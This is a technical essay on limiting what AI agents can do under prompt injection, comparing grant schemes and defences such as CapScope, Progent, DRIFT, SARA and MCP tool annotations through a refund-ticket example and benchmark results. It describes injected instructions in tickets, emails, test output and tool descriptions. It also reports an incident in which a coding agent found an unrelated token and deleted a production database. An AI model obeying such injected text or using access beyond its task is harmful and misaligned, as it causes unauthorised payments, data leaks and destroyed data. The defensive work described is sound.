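Without the audience check, anyone who obtained a token for the ticket system could use it to request refunds. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids servers from passing on tokens they receive. If the refund server contacts a payment company, it needs a separate token from that company's own authorization server. Comparing the identifiers in step 3 prevents a different attack, in which someone who controls one authorization server gets the client to send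 them a code or token from another. The Agentic AI Foundation lists this comparison among the changes in the July revision. The protection is incomplete, though, because authorization servers don't yet have to send the identifier, and a client continues without it if the server hasn't advertised that it sends one.

A tool server doesn't have to support authorization, and one that runs on the same machine as the agent should take its credentials from its environment instead of using the authorization procedure. Short token lifetimes are recommended but not required.

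Even a server that follows every rule gets little information about the individual call. A scope such as `refunds:create` doesn't include a customer or an order number, so an injected refund carries the same token as a proper one. Surapani and colleagues mention an OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that adds structured details of a particular transaction, and the shop could use it to name the customer.

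A refused call can also lead to a wider token. After a 403 error, a client that acts for a user should normally request a new token with its previous scopes plus the missing ones. A hostile ticket can therefore make a permission request appear on the employee's screen by getting the model to attempt something the token doesn't cover. The employee needs to see which call prompted the request before answering it.

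### Keeping the secret away from the model

A credential proxy holds the shop's payment key and adds it to outgoing requests, so the key never appears in the model's input or in a file the agent can open. Similarly, the operator of Agent libOS fixes the addresses and credentials, and the model can choose only from a list of registered services and methods.

This prevents the leaks that NVIDIA's testers exploited when they got agents to repeat passwords in a chat. It also limits the attacker to the agent's own session. If he had a copy of the key, he could bypass the gate by sending requests from his own machine until the shop replaced the key.

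But an attacker who controls the model can use the key without seeing it. If the hostile ticket makes the model request a 9,000-dollar refund, the proxy adds the key to that request as it does to any other. The proxy is useful for authorisation because every request that needs the key has to pass through it. The shop can therefore have it check the grant before adding the key.

### Creating, checking and narrowing capabilities

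*Authority Is Not a String* sets out exact rules for such a check in coding agents. Its harness, CapScope, defines a capability as a pair Cap[e, φ], where e is a type of effect (read, write or execute) and φ is a true-or-false test of a call's arguments. The capability covers a proposed call to tool t with arguments a if t has effect e and φ(a) is true. For file tools, the harness resolves any links in the path, and φ(a) is true if the resulting path lies inside a permitted folder. For commands, the harness tests each part of a compound command separately, so permission to run the test program pytest doesn't extend to a second command joined to it.

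Only one rule, Mint, creates authority. Before the agent opens any file, a separate model call reads the user's request and the names of the project's files, and proposes the permissions the task will need. Ordinary code checks this proposal, turns it into a ceiling, D, on what any agent in the session can receive, and then freezes D. If the task turns out to need something else, the model can't approve its own request, but the harness can ask the user for one more capability, which counts as a new Mint.

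The Invoke rule applies to every call. Each agent has its own set of capabilities, Σ, which the harness stores outside the model's input. A call runs only if some capability in the calling agent's Σ covers it, regardless of what led the model to propose it.

The Derive rule applies when an agent hands part of its job to a sub-agent, a separate session with its own input. The first agent requests a set of capabilities, C′, for the sub-agent. The harness keeps a requested capability c′ = Cap[e, φ′] only if the ceiling contains a capability c = Cap[e, φ] for the same effect e, where φ′(a) implies φ(a) for all arguments a. Permission to write anywhere in the folder `src` can become permission to write only the file `src/parser.py`, but not the reverse. Software can't make this comparison for arbitrary tests, so CapScope describes each φ as a folder or a list of commands, which are easy to compare.

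Together, these rules imply that no agent can exceed what Mint created, however many times agents hand work on. A call needs a capability in Σ, and every capability in Σ comes from D, either directly or through Derive, which can only drop requests. This result assumes that every call passes through the harness, that the tests are correct and that no attacker has tampered with the file names.

The main agent can hold fewer permissions than it is allowed to grant. In the paper's example, a developer asks the main agent to repair a login module. The main agent starts a runner, which runs the tests, and a patcher, which edits the source code. The test output contains a hostile instruction for the runner to replace a signing key in the source folder. A single policy for the whole task would permit this attack, because the repair requires write access to that folder. CapScope gives write access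 only to the patcher, so it refuses the runner's call.

The evaluation consisted of 300 runs with one model, qwen3.5-flash. The researchers combined four kinds of control with five small Python repairs and five places for the hostile text, and ran each combination three times.

| Control | Attack carried out | Repair completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
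| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

Under CapScope the model still proposed the attacker's action in 34 runs, so most of the improvement over having no control came from CapScope refusing calls rather than from the model being more careful. All three successful attacks came through a file of project instructions that the harness loads automatically. According to the paper, attacks can still succeed if a grant is wider than the subtask needs, or if hostile text influences which capabilities the main agent requests for a sub-agent. Derive can't detect the second problem as long as the request stays under the ceiling, and an attacker who knew the design would presumably try to exploit it.

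The main drawback was the added time. The mean time more than doubled, partly because the model often repeated refused calls. Two of the seven repair failures occurred because the initial proposal had left out a necessary write permission. The experiment didn't include longer jobs, which would probably cause more such omissions.

CapScope also does not fully implement Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, in which a program presents the particular capability under which it is acting. The model instead gives a path as text, and CapScope accepts the path if any capability in the agent's set covers it. If a support agent's set covered two customers' orders, a ticket from one customer could still lead the agent to use its permission for the other customer's orders.

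Surapani and colleagues describe another way to narrow authority, using a type of token called a macaroon. Its holder can add restrictions, such as a time limit or a single recipient, before handing it to a sub-agent. The restrictions work only if the receiving service supports them, and few tool servers do so far.

### Agent libOS's admission rule

Agents in Zhang's Agent libOS can load new skills, write their own tools and start further agents while they run. The design principle is that none of this may add to what they can do to existing resources. A request r from a running agent p goes ahead only if it satisfies the following condition, in which ∧ means "and":

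OpAdmit(p, r) = live(p) ∧ cap(C, r) ∧ ceiling(M, r) ∧ policyOrHuman(p, r) ∧ budget(p, r) ∧ primitive(r)

C is the agent's set of capabilities and M describes the limits of its current task. For a refund, the six parts amount to this:

- **live:** the agent making the request is a process that is still running.
- **cap:** it holds a capability for refunds on this order.
- **ceiling:** its current task includes refunds.
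- **policyOrHuman:** a fixed rule or a person permits the call.
- **budget:** the agent has not used up its allowance of calls, data and computing time.
- **primitive:** the call goes through the runtime's own code for refunds, which establishes exactly which order it concerns.

No check can replace another because each depends on different facts. A support agent may hold a capability for refunds that lasts all month, but if today's task is only to summarise complaints, the task's ceiling rules the refund out. If a person's approval could make up for a missing capability, an attacker would only need one careless click from an employee. If an unspent budget could make up for it, any agent with some budget left could call any tool. A call must therefore pass every check, because accepting either of two would let the attacker choose the easier one.

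The rule still depends on the operator writing an explicit ceiling. Without one, the runtime creates a default record that doesn't restrict capabilities the operator grants later. An explicit ceiling is also easy to get wrong, because omitting the list of permitted effects adds no restriction, while an empty list forbids all effects. In the older format, an empty list meant no restriction.

Zhang also covers how to count uses of a capability when the connection fails. The runtime reserves one use before it sends a request. If the reply to a refund request never arrives, the refund may or may not have gone through, so the runtime counts the use and doesn't repeat the request automatically. It restores the use only if it can confirm that the request was never sent. Without these rules, a lost reply could result in two payments under a grant for one refund.

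In 33 scripted tasks, the full runtime carried out 119 actions, none of them unauthorised, and refused no permitted action. A plain wrapper that simply ran the tools carried out 29, of which 20 were unauthorised. When Zhang removed the rule that a child process gets no more than its parent grants, one unauthorised action got through. Removing the separation of agents' memory let two through. Removing the approval step let none through, so these tests don't show that it is necessary. Zhang didn't report removing the ceiling or the budget.

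A further 12 runs used a real model. In three of them, the agent had to issue one partial refund in a simulated customer portal and ignore an instruction that a customer had planted there. All 12 runs were safe and completed the task. But they tested only one model on a small set of tasks, and a run in which the model ignores the planted instruction is weak evidence of whether the runtime would have stopped the model from following it.

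### Standing approvals, broad tokens and leftover grants

Suppose the harness asks an employee to approve a 20-dollar refund, and the employee clicks "always allow". If the harness records only the tool's name, that click also approves a 9,000-dollar refund next week. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many approval requests produce fatigue and broad "remember my approval" grants, while too few leave old authority in use. Agent libOS also offers standing answers, within limits set by the operator, but it has a separate capability for approving a single action. When the agent resumes after an approval, the runtime checks again that the agent, the resource and the arguments are the ones the person approved. For the shop, a standing approval is reasonable for reading orders but not for paying out money.

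An incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, showed that a broad token can cause damage even without an attacker. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates it to 24 April 2026. The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate system for testing. According to founder Jer Crane's account in the Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, the agent ran into a problem with its credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume, which held the live database and its backups. The newest other backup was three months old, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*.

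Crane had created the token to manage web domains and says he didn't know that it could also delete data. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) confirms that the token was long-lived and covered the whole account. Crane's company had given the agent written rules against destructive commands, but these had no effect on what the token permitted. The agent's widely quoted "confession" is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because the agent produced it when Crane asked for an explanation. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, notes that the agent got the same response from Railway's interface as an automated deployment script would have.

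Railway recovered the data and now allows 48 hours to undo a deletion made through that interface, as its dashboard already did. This makes the mistake easier to reverse but doesn't limit what the token permits. If the token had covered only domains, Railway would have refused the deletion, whatever the agent guessed. A credential proxy would also have helped, because there would have been no token on the disk for the agent to find. The shop has more reason than PocketOS to rely on narrow grants, since it may be unable to recover a refund once the money has left its account.

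A grant's expiry time is a guess about how long the job will take. Surapani and colleagues note that a token may still be valid after the task is finished, or may expire partway through. The shop should therefore revoke a refund grant as soon as an employee closes the ticket, and rely on the expiry time only if nobody closes it.

How quickly revocation works depends on what the refund service checks. If it looks up every grant in the shop's records, a revoked grant fails at the next call. If it accepts any correctly signed token that hasn't expired, a revoked grant keeps working until the token expires, which is a good reason to make tokens short-lived. But OAuth clients may also hold a refresh token, which they can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. A client whose access tokens last ten minutes may therefore keep its access for months, so revoking the grant has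 to include revoking the refresh token. Restoring an agent from a saved state can also bring back old permissions. When Agent libOS starts a new copy of an agent this way, it gives the copy only the saved permissions still in force.

### A grant for one ticket

For the hostile ticket, the shop could issue this grant:

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Grantor | The employee who started the session, under the shop's refund rules |
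| Agent | The support agent's session for ticket 5012 |
| User | The employee, acting on a request from customer 318 |
| Resource | Orders that belong to customer 318 |
| Operations | Refund |
| Expiry | 30 minutes, or when the ticket closes |
| Uses | One |
| Passing on | Not permitted |

The harness creates the grant with ordinary code. It takes the customer's number from the account that sent the ticket, never from the ticket's text, because an attacker could write any number there. If tickets arrive by email, the shop has to verify the sender first, because sender addresses are easy to forge.

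When the model calls `issue_refund`, the harness attaches the grant's identifier, which the model can neither see nor change. The refund service then does the following:

1. It looks up the grant and checks that it belongs to this session, permits refunds, has not expired and has a use left.
2. It looks up the order in the shop's database and reads which customer placed it.
3. It compares that customer with the one in the grant and refuses the call if they differ.
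4. It marks the grant as used and sends the refund to the payment company.

Call B fails at step 3. The model can name any order, but it can't change who placed the order or which customer the grant is for. The payment company can't compare the two customers, so the refund service must hold the payment key, and the agent must have no other way to reach the payment company.

The employee asked the agent to work through all of the day's tickets. If one session reads them all and holds a grant for each customer, the hostile ticket can make the model request a refund under another customer's grant, and the refund service will accept it. The shop can avoid this by starting a sub-agent for each ticket and giving it only that ticket's text and that customer's grant. Ordinary code should match grants to tickets, because hostile text could influence a model's choice, as it can when CapScope's main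 agent requests capabilities for its sub-agents.

Calls A and C concern the sender's own order, so they pass the customer check, but the grant allows only one of them. Call D uses `send_email`, which this grant doesn't cover, but the agent's ordinary work requires separate authority to send email.

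## Fitting permissions to the task and changing them while it runs

The grant for ticket 5012 works because the shop knows in advance what a refund ticket may require. Other agents get requests that nobody planned for, and a single fixed policy covering all those requests has to permit whatever any one of them needs.

A separate policy for each task would be tighter, but the user's request doesn't always specify what the task requires. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a colleague requests in an email, the agent can't know which tools it needs until it has read the email, and by then it has read text that an attacker may have written.

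Such tasks are rare in AgentDojo, the best-known benchmark. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only 6 of its 97 tasks in which the agent has to revise its plan after seeing data. When the task is to pay the bill in a named file, for example, anyone can predict before the agent starts that it will need one call to read the file and another to send the money. A defence that holds the agent to its first plan therefore makes it fail few AgentDojo tasks, but may make it fail many more in other work.

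### Three times to write a policy

A developer can write the policy by hand before any task arrives. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for IBM's agent CUGA. In a demonstration, a rule triggered by the wording of a request blocks an order to delete every contact in a customer database. A reworded request gets past this rule, and the agent writes code that would delete a database. A second rule checks which tools the code calls and pauses the run until a person confirms. With five hand-written policies, the agent's success rate on 26 office tasks rose from 46.2 to 78.2 percent, partly because the policies steered it away from unreliable interfaces. The tests included no attacks, so this result concerns reliability. A developer who writes policies by hand, however, has to foresee each kind of task.

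A model can instead write the policy from the user's request before the agent reads any outside data, as in CapScope. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that a policy written at the start was enough to reduce attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 2.5 percent. But the model has to guess every tool the task will need.

The remaining option is to let the policy change during the run. The model that proposes a change may already have read the attacker's text, so the system needs a safe way to decide which changes to accept.

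### Progent's rules

Progent is a system that puts a check between the agent and its tools. A policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool under stated conditions. The conditions can compare numbers, look up a value in a list or match a text pattern, and a rule can combine them with "and", "or" and "not". When a call arrives, Progent does the following:

1. It selects the rules for that tool.
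2. It tries the "forbid" rules first, and refuses the call if the conditions of any of them hold.
3. It then tries the "allow" rules, and runs the call if the conditions of one of them hold.
4. If no rule applies, it refuses the call.

By default, the model receives an error message with the reason for the refusal and can try something else. The developer can also have Progent stop the run or ask the user.

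A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools. After each call, a model decides whether the policy might need to change. It is given the request and the call but not the result, so that hostile text in the result can't affect this decision. If the policy might need to change, a model reads the result and proposes a new one. An organisation can also set fixed rules that override any policy a model writes.

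### From policy 1 to policy 5

In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the actions in an email from Alice with the subject "TODOs for the week". In it, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account.

| Policy | What the agent has just learned | Calls it permits | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's request | `search_emails` for this sender and subject | Initial policy |
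| 2 | Alice's list | Also `read_emails`, `get_slack_info` and `send_slack_msg` | Expansion, needs approval |
| 3 | The user's Slack name, `alice` | As before, but Slack messages only to `alice` | Narrowing, automatic |
| 4 | The text of 20 recent emails | As in policy 3 | None |
| 5 | The refusal of a hostile call | As in policy 4 | None |

One of the 20 emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com. The manipulated agent calls `send_email`, and Progent blocks the call because policy 4 has no rule for that tool. The agent then posts its summary to Slack as the user wanted.

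The model that proposes policies reads the same emails, so it might also follow the instruction and propose adding `send_email`. Progent would classify this as an expansion and require approval. Both the attacker's request and the one from Alice's list came from text in the inbox, so Progent would treat them alike and leave the decision to the approver.

### How the solver classifies a change

Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P permits. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), which includes the case where nothing changes. It is an expansion if it permits at least one call that P refuses.

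There are far too many possible calls to compare one by one. Progent therefore translates both policies into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of conditions. For each tool, let Φ(v) be true if the old policy permits a call with arguments v, meaning that no "forbid" rule applies and at least one "allow" rule does. Let Φ′(v) be the same for the new policy. The change is a narrowing if, for every tool,

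∀v: Φ′(v) ⇒ Φ(v)

In effect, the solver looks for a counterexample, a call that the new policy permits and the old one refuses. Suppose the shop's policy permits refunds of up to 90 dollars on order 7731. Lowering the limit to 50 dollars is a narrowing. Raising it to 9,000 dollars is an expansion, and a refund of 91 dollars is a counterexample. Replacing order 7731 with order 7732 is also an expansion, even though the policy still covers only one order.

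CapScope can make similar comparisons only for folders and lists of commands. Progent's conditions are more general, but still simple enough for a solver to compare. Shi and colleagues call the resulting property monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of permitted calls can shrink but not grow between two approvals. The solver compares formulas and doesn't interpret the text of an email, so an attacker can't change its result with persuasive text.

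### What the tests of Progent measured

Progent reduced attack success from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo, and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. GPT-4o acted as the agent and wrote the policies. On AgentDojo, the researchers added fixed rules that permitted harmless reading tools, and left out two attacks that only promote one hotel over another.

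In these runs, Progent approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, so the solver's answers didn't change which policies took effect. The 1.0 percent attack success rate shows that GPT-4o wrote tight policies and mostly didn't add what the attacker wanted, but it is little evidence of how much monotonic confinement helps. Even attacks that told the policy writer to permit more tools raised the success rate only slightly.

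Refusing every expansion gave a somewhat lower attack success rate than approving them all. Manual approval reduced the rate to 0, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who never permits `send_money` without a fixed recipient and rejects any change that adds a malicious address. A real employee would first have to find out that the address was malicious.

Only 6 percent of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions that needed approval, which suggests the reviewer would have little to do. The share would presumably be higher for tasks where the agent often discovers new steps as it works.

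The results also depend on the model. In *DRIFT*, which presents a competing design, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested Progent with GPT-4o-mini and measured attack success rates of 9.4 percent on AgentDojo and 15.8 percent on ASB. These figures don't refute the original ones, because GPT-4o-mini is a weaker model and competitors have little reason to tune each other's systems carefully. They do suggest that the safety of automatic approval is limited by the model that writes the policies.

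### What monotonic confinement leaves open

The guarantee prevents silent expansion but not misuse of calls the policy already permits. Policy 4 allows any message to `alice`, so the hostile email could still put false statements into the summary. Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs.

Narrowing a policy can also be harmful. Policy 2 lets the agent send Slack messages to anyone, and the next update restricts them to the name that `get_slack_info` returned. If an attacker could edit that profile, the update would restrict the messages to the attacker's account instead. Progent would apply this update without asking for approval, because the solver would correctly classify it as a narrowing. The solver only compares the two sets of allowed calls and can't determine which recipient the user meant.

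The model may write too broad a first policy because the user's request was vague, and everything the policy allows then remains available until a later update removes it. If an approver accepts an attacker's expansion of the policy, the new permissions are as valid as any others.

In one of its two installation modes, Progent works as a proxy that needs no change to the agent's code but can't check tools built into the agent.

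### DRIFT

DRIFT relies more on a model's judgement. It has three parts:

1. Before the agent reads any data, a planner writes the shortest sequence of tool calls that should complete the task, with a checklist of acceptable arguments for each call. If the user wants a flight from Paris to London, the checklist rules out one from London to New York.
2. During the run, a validator compares each call with the plan. If a call departs from the plan, the validator classes its tool as read, write or execute. It accepts every departure that only reads. For the others, a model judges whether the call serves the user's purpose. If so, DRIFT adds the call to the plan, and otherwise it asks the user.
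3. An isolator checks each tool result for instructions that conflict with the user's request, and removes them before they enter the agent's memory.

Li and colleagues tested the parts on AgentDojo by adding them one at a time, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. They counted every question to the user as a refusal.

| Parts in use | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
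|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.55% | 48.27% | 30.67% |
| Planner | 43.22% | 36.17% | 2.14% |
| Planner and validator | 58.48% | 45.82% | 5.41% |
| All three | 57.29% | 50.93% | 1.35% |
| Isolator only | 61.49% | 50.09% | 8.96% |

The fixed plan stopped most attacks, but it also prevented the agent from completing about a third of the tasks it could otherwise do. Fixed and changing plans did about equally well on tasks of one or two steps, but the fixed plan's success rate fell sharply on tasks of three or more steps.

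The validator recovered most of the lost tasks, but more than doubled attack success, because it sometimes accepted a departure that served the attacker. DRIFT can expand its own policy without asking anyone, so it doesn't have what Progent calls monotonic confinement. It also allows reading tools automatically, which is risky if they include tools that fetch web pages, as Shavit found.

### Certificates drawn only from the user's message

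Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, don't let outside data enlarge permissions at all. Their gateway writes a short-lived certificate from the user's message alone, excluding attachments, web pages, tool results and the model's earlier output. The certificate lists the kinds of action the user asked for, such as reading or deleting, the resources concerned and the largest acceptable effect. Each call has to fit both the certificate and the organisation's fixed policy, so a faulty certificate can't permit anything the policy forbids, though it may permit more than the user wanted.

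If a task has several steps, the user can authorise them one at a time. Suppose a user asks the agent to find duplicate records and then delete the one the user picks. The first certificate covers only finding and showing the records. The gateway issues a second certificate, for deletion, after the user picks a record.

Zhu and Wang tested the system with three open models on tasks they wrote themselves. In 198 trials with hostile or ambiguous tasks, no unsafe action ran, although the gateway accepted 40 unsafe drafts for later review. The absence of unsafe actions is weak evidence, because the agent completed no task outright in the 108 trials with harmless tasks. In 36 of those it produced a draft for review, and in 67 the model made a malformed call.

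In 24 of the 40 unsafe drafts, the certificate did not adequately limit what the agent could create. This fits a separate test in which the same models correctly identified the kind of action in 73 to 85 percent of requests, but the exact resources in only 18 to 58 percent. Any design in which a model writes the policy could have this problem. When Zhu and Wang rescored the recorded runs, stricter checks on the limits eliminated all 40 unsafe drafts but also reduced the share of harmless trials that produced a draft from 33.3 to 13.9 percent.

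### Filling in authority and enlarging it

Excluding outside data from permission decisions is safe but often impractical, because the agent needs some of that data to do what the user has already authorised. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent can learn the file's identifier only by searching, and using it in the next call fills in a detail of the task the user authorised. If the search result also contains a request to send a copy to attacker@example.com, following it would add a recipient the user didn't authorise. The identifier and the address come from the same untrusted source, so a gate can't distinguish them by origin alone.

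The paper's system, SARA, tries to distinguish them in five steps:

1. It turns the user's request into a list of permitted operations, each with its scope.
2. A separate model call reads every tool result without the user's goal and records any action that the text urges, including the tool and the arguments. An address in a contact list leaves no record, but the same address in an instruction to forward a report does.
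3. Once it has found such an instruction, SARA reviews every later call that would have an outside effect.
4. A reviewed call must fit the user's request and build on earlier permitted calls. Each argument must come from the request, from the result of an earlier permitted call or from a harmless default.
5. If a value first appeared in an instruction from outside, finding it again in a later result doesn't make it acceptable. Only the user's own request can do that.

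With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, SARA reduced attack success from 15.79 to 0.06 percent on AgentDojo and from 16.07 to 0.17 percent on AgentDyn. Without the check on arguments, attack success rose to 2.49 and 2.73 percent. Checking the purpose of a call isn't enough, because an attack can leave the user's task intact and change only the recipient. Without the record of earlier permitted calls, successful attacks remained rare, but the share of AgentDyn tasks completed under attack fell from 54.92 to 42.10 percent because SARA could no longer confirm where legitimate identifiers came from.

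SARA gives no formal guarantee, because language models make its main judgements. If the model in step 2 misses a hostile instruction and finds no other, the review never starts. The tests used four standard wordings for the injected text, none designed to evade detection by that model. SARA also roughly doubled the amount of text the models processed.

The paper excludes cases where a user tells the agent to follow whatever instructions a document contains, because the user has then let the document's writer choose the agent's actions. The request in Progent's example, to carry out the actions in Alice's email, comes close to this.

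### What an approval request must show

All these designs leave, or could leave, some decisions to a person, but the papers on them didn't test how well ordinary users decide. To make an informed decision, an approver needs to see the exact call, where each value in it came from and what the call would do.

Progent asks the user to approve a rule, which may cover many future calls. By accepting policy 2, the user let the agent message anyone on Slack until policy 3 took effect. A request to approve a rule should show the most harmful call that the rule would newly permit. Approving a single call is safer, provided nobody can change the call afterwards. Zhu and Wang's gateway ties the approval to a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the call's arguments. If the user approves deleting record 123 and the model then tries to delete record 124, the hashes differ and the gateway refuses the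 call.

A request for confirmation should show the call's effect, because a tool name and an order number mean little to someone checking requests between phone calls. Ordinary code should work out how much money would move, who would receive it and whether the shop could get it back. Zhu and Wang's gateway similarly calculates the impact of a risky call before asking for confirmation.

SARA's record of where arguments come from would be useful even in a system that leaves the decision to a person. An employee may find an amount of $9,000 plausible until they see that it comes from the customer's message and that the order record gives a different price.

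For call A, the request for a 9,000-dollar refund on the sender's own order, the employee could see this:

| Item | What the employee sees |
|---|---|
| Call | `issue_refund` for order 7731, 9,000 dollars |
| Effect | Pays 9,000 dollars to the customer's card; the shop may be unable to recover it |
| Source of the order number | The customer's account |
| Source of the amount | The text of the customer's ticket; the order record says 90 dollars |
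| Rule exceeded | Refunds up to the price paid |
| Scope of approval | This call only, once |

Ordinary code has to fill in this table from the call and the shop's records. If the model wrote the explanation, the attacker could supply a persuasive reason for the refund. Zhu and Wang list exhausting the reviewers with plausible drafts as a separate attack, so the number of requests also needs a limit.

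### The cost in unfinished tasks

AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, and 560 attack cases. Every task requires the agent to revise its plan and includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's request to log in, so a defence can't do well by ignoring all instructions in outside data. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo.

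Li and colleagues tested ten defences in AgentDyn and concluded that almost all either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work. The tool filter, DRIFT and CaMeL failed many tasks because they depended on the initial plan. CaMeL, for example, turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any data. Progent failed many because its model struggled to write accurate rules for a larger set of tools. The criticism of DRIFT is especially credible because three of DRIFT's developers also worked on AgentDyn.

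*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* reports figures for several of these defences running on GPT-4o-mini, but not for Progent or DRIFT. The table also includes IPIGuard, which plans in advance how the results of some calls will feed into others. The completion rates are for runs without attacks.

| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDyn tasks completed | Attack success on AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
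| None | 72.46% | 65.01% | 16.07% |
| Tool filter | 66.67% | 44.21% | 1.83% |
| IPIGuard | 69.93% | 42.55% | 0.71% |
| CaMeL | 40.94% | 25.30% | 0.12% |
| SARA | 66.67% | 56.03% | 0.17% |

IPIGuard lowered the agent's score by less than 3 percentage points on AgentDojo but by more than 22 on AgentDyn. A company that chose it based on the AgentDojo result could see a much larger drop than it expected. SARA lowered the score by 9 points on AgentDyn, the smallest drop among the four defences in the table, but SARA's own developers ran the comparison.

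The absolute numbers are less certain. The comparison used 141 harmless tasks from what it calls AgentDyn, but the AgentDyn paper lists only 60, so the larger set may include easier tasks. This might explain why CaMeL completed a quarter of the tasks here but none in the DRIFT paper's tests with the same model. GPT-4o-mini is also an old model. In further tests of SARA, agents that made more errors with their tools seemed worse at finding another way after a refusal, so current models may lose fewer tasks.

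### Refund tickets under a changing policy

If the shop used Progent for the request to work through today's tickets, the initial policy could permit `search_tickets` and `read_order` but no particular refund, because the request names no order. Each refund would then require expanding the policy. With 40 refund tickets a day, the employee would have to answer 40 approval requests and might prefer to issue the refunds without the agent.

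The shop can avoid most of these requests with one hand-written rule that lets the agent refund an order placed by the customer who wrote the ticket, up to the price paid. Ordinary code looks up the customer and the price in the shop's records, so these values only fill in the details of a permission the shop has already given. Anything beyond the rule goes to the employee. Call A exceeds the price, call B concerns another customer's order, and call D sends customer records to an address that no rule permits, so all three would produce an approval request or a refusal. Call C, the undeserved refund of 90 dollars, fits the rule, so the gate permits it without an approval request.

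## Checking what tool providers claim about their tools

The shop's refund rule works only if the gate applies it to every tool that pays out money. The shop can be sure which of its own tools do this, but if `issue_refund` comes from another company's MCP server, the shop has only that company's claim about what the tool does. A provider claim may be false because the company is dishonest, an attacker has broken into its server, or a developer made a mistake.

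### What the gate and the model take from a provider

Under the Model Context Protocol's current specification, *Tools* (2026), a server answers a request for its tool list with a definition of each tool. The definition contains the tool's name, a description, a schema for its arguments and, optionally, labels describing its behaviour.

| Provider claim | Use | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|---|
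| Identity of the server | The harness decides whether to connect and which token to send | The attacker receives the calls and the data in them |
| Tool name | The gate compares it with the allowlist | A call to an approved name runs a different tool |
| Description | The model decides when to use the tool | The model picks the wrong tool or follows instructions hidden in the text |
| Argument schema | The model fills in the fields, and the harness checks their form | The model sends data that the tool does not need |
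| Behaviour labels | The gate decides whether to ask for confirmation | A harmful call runs without review |

A false schema can do harm even if it contains no hostile instruction. If a parcel-tracking tool has a required field called `customer_record`, the model will fill it in, and the data will go to the provider. A schema can also mark an argument for copying into the header of the web request, where other machines on the network path can read it. The specification advises providers not to mark passwords or personal data this way, but doesn't forbid it.

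Tool names are meant to be unique only within one server, so two servers can both offer a tool called `search`. The specification recommends adding a server identifier to the tool's name, and warns against using the name the server gives itself for this, because another server may share it. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, cites research showing that clients often cannot specify which tool they mean, so a malicious server can take over calls intended for another. An entry on the shop's allowlist should therefore combine the tool's name with a server address that the shop itself has recorded.

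### The four behaviour labels

The protocol calls its labels annotations. A post of March 2026 by the Model Context Protocol project lists four that describe behaviour, with their defaults and examples of how a client might use them:

| Label | What "true" means | Default | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation |
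| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something rather than only add | true | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties or systems | true | Examine its output for hostile text |

By default, a tool without labels counts as one that may destroy data and shouldn't be called twice. A false label removes this protection. If a provider wrongly sets `idempotentHint` to true on a refund tool, a harness that retries after a lost reply may refund the customer twice. A false `readOnlyHint` removes two precautions at once, because `destructiveHint` only applies to tools that aren't read-only, according to an older reference page of the Model Context Protocol.

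The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, tells clients never to base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers. But each client decides which servers to trust, and according to the March post, most trust any server that has been installed. The rule offers little protection there, because these clients trust the provider's annotations as soon as an employee installs the server.

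When the protocol's developers first discussed annotations, its co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers wondered how a client could use a flag it can't trust. A client can at least use a label that only adds a check, such as one that marks a tool as destructive. A read-only label removes a check, so the shop needs its own evidence before relying on it. The March post similarly distinguishes hints from contracts, and leaves anything safety depends on to authorisation, network controls or a sandbox. An interest group is considering six proposals to change the annotations, but a dishonest provider could falsify new labels as easily as the old ones.

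### Persuading the model and misleading the gate

Poisoned descriptions and false declarations need different defences. A poisoned description contains text meant to persuade the model to request a harmful call. It is a form of indirect prompt injection, and a model that resists manipulation may ignore it. A false declaration changes what the gate permits without having to persuade the model, so a more resistant model doesn't correct the error.

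### Poisoned descriptions and isolated planning

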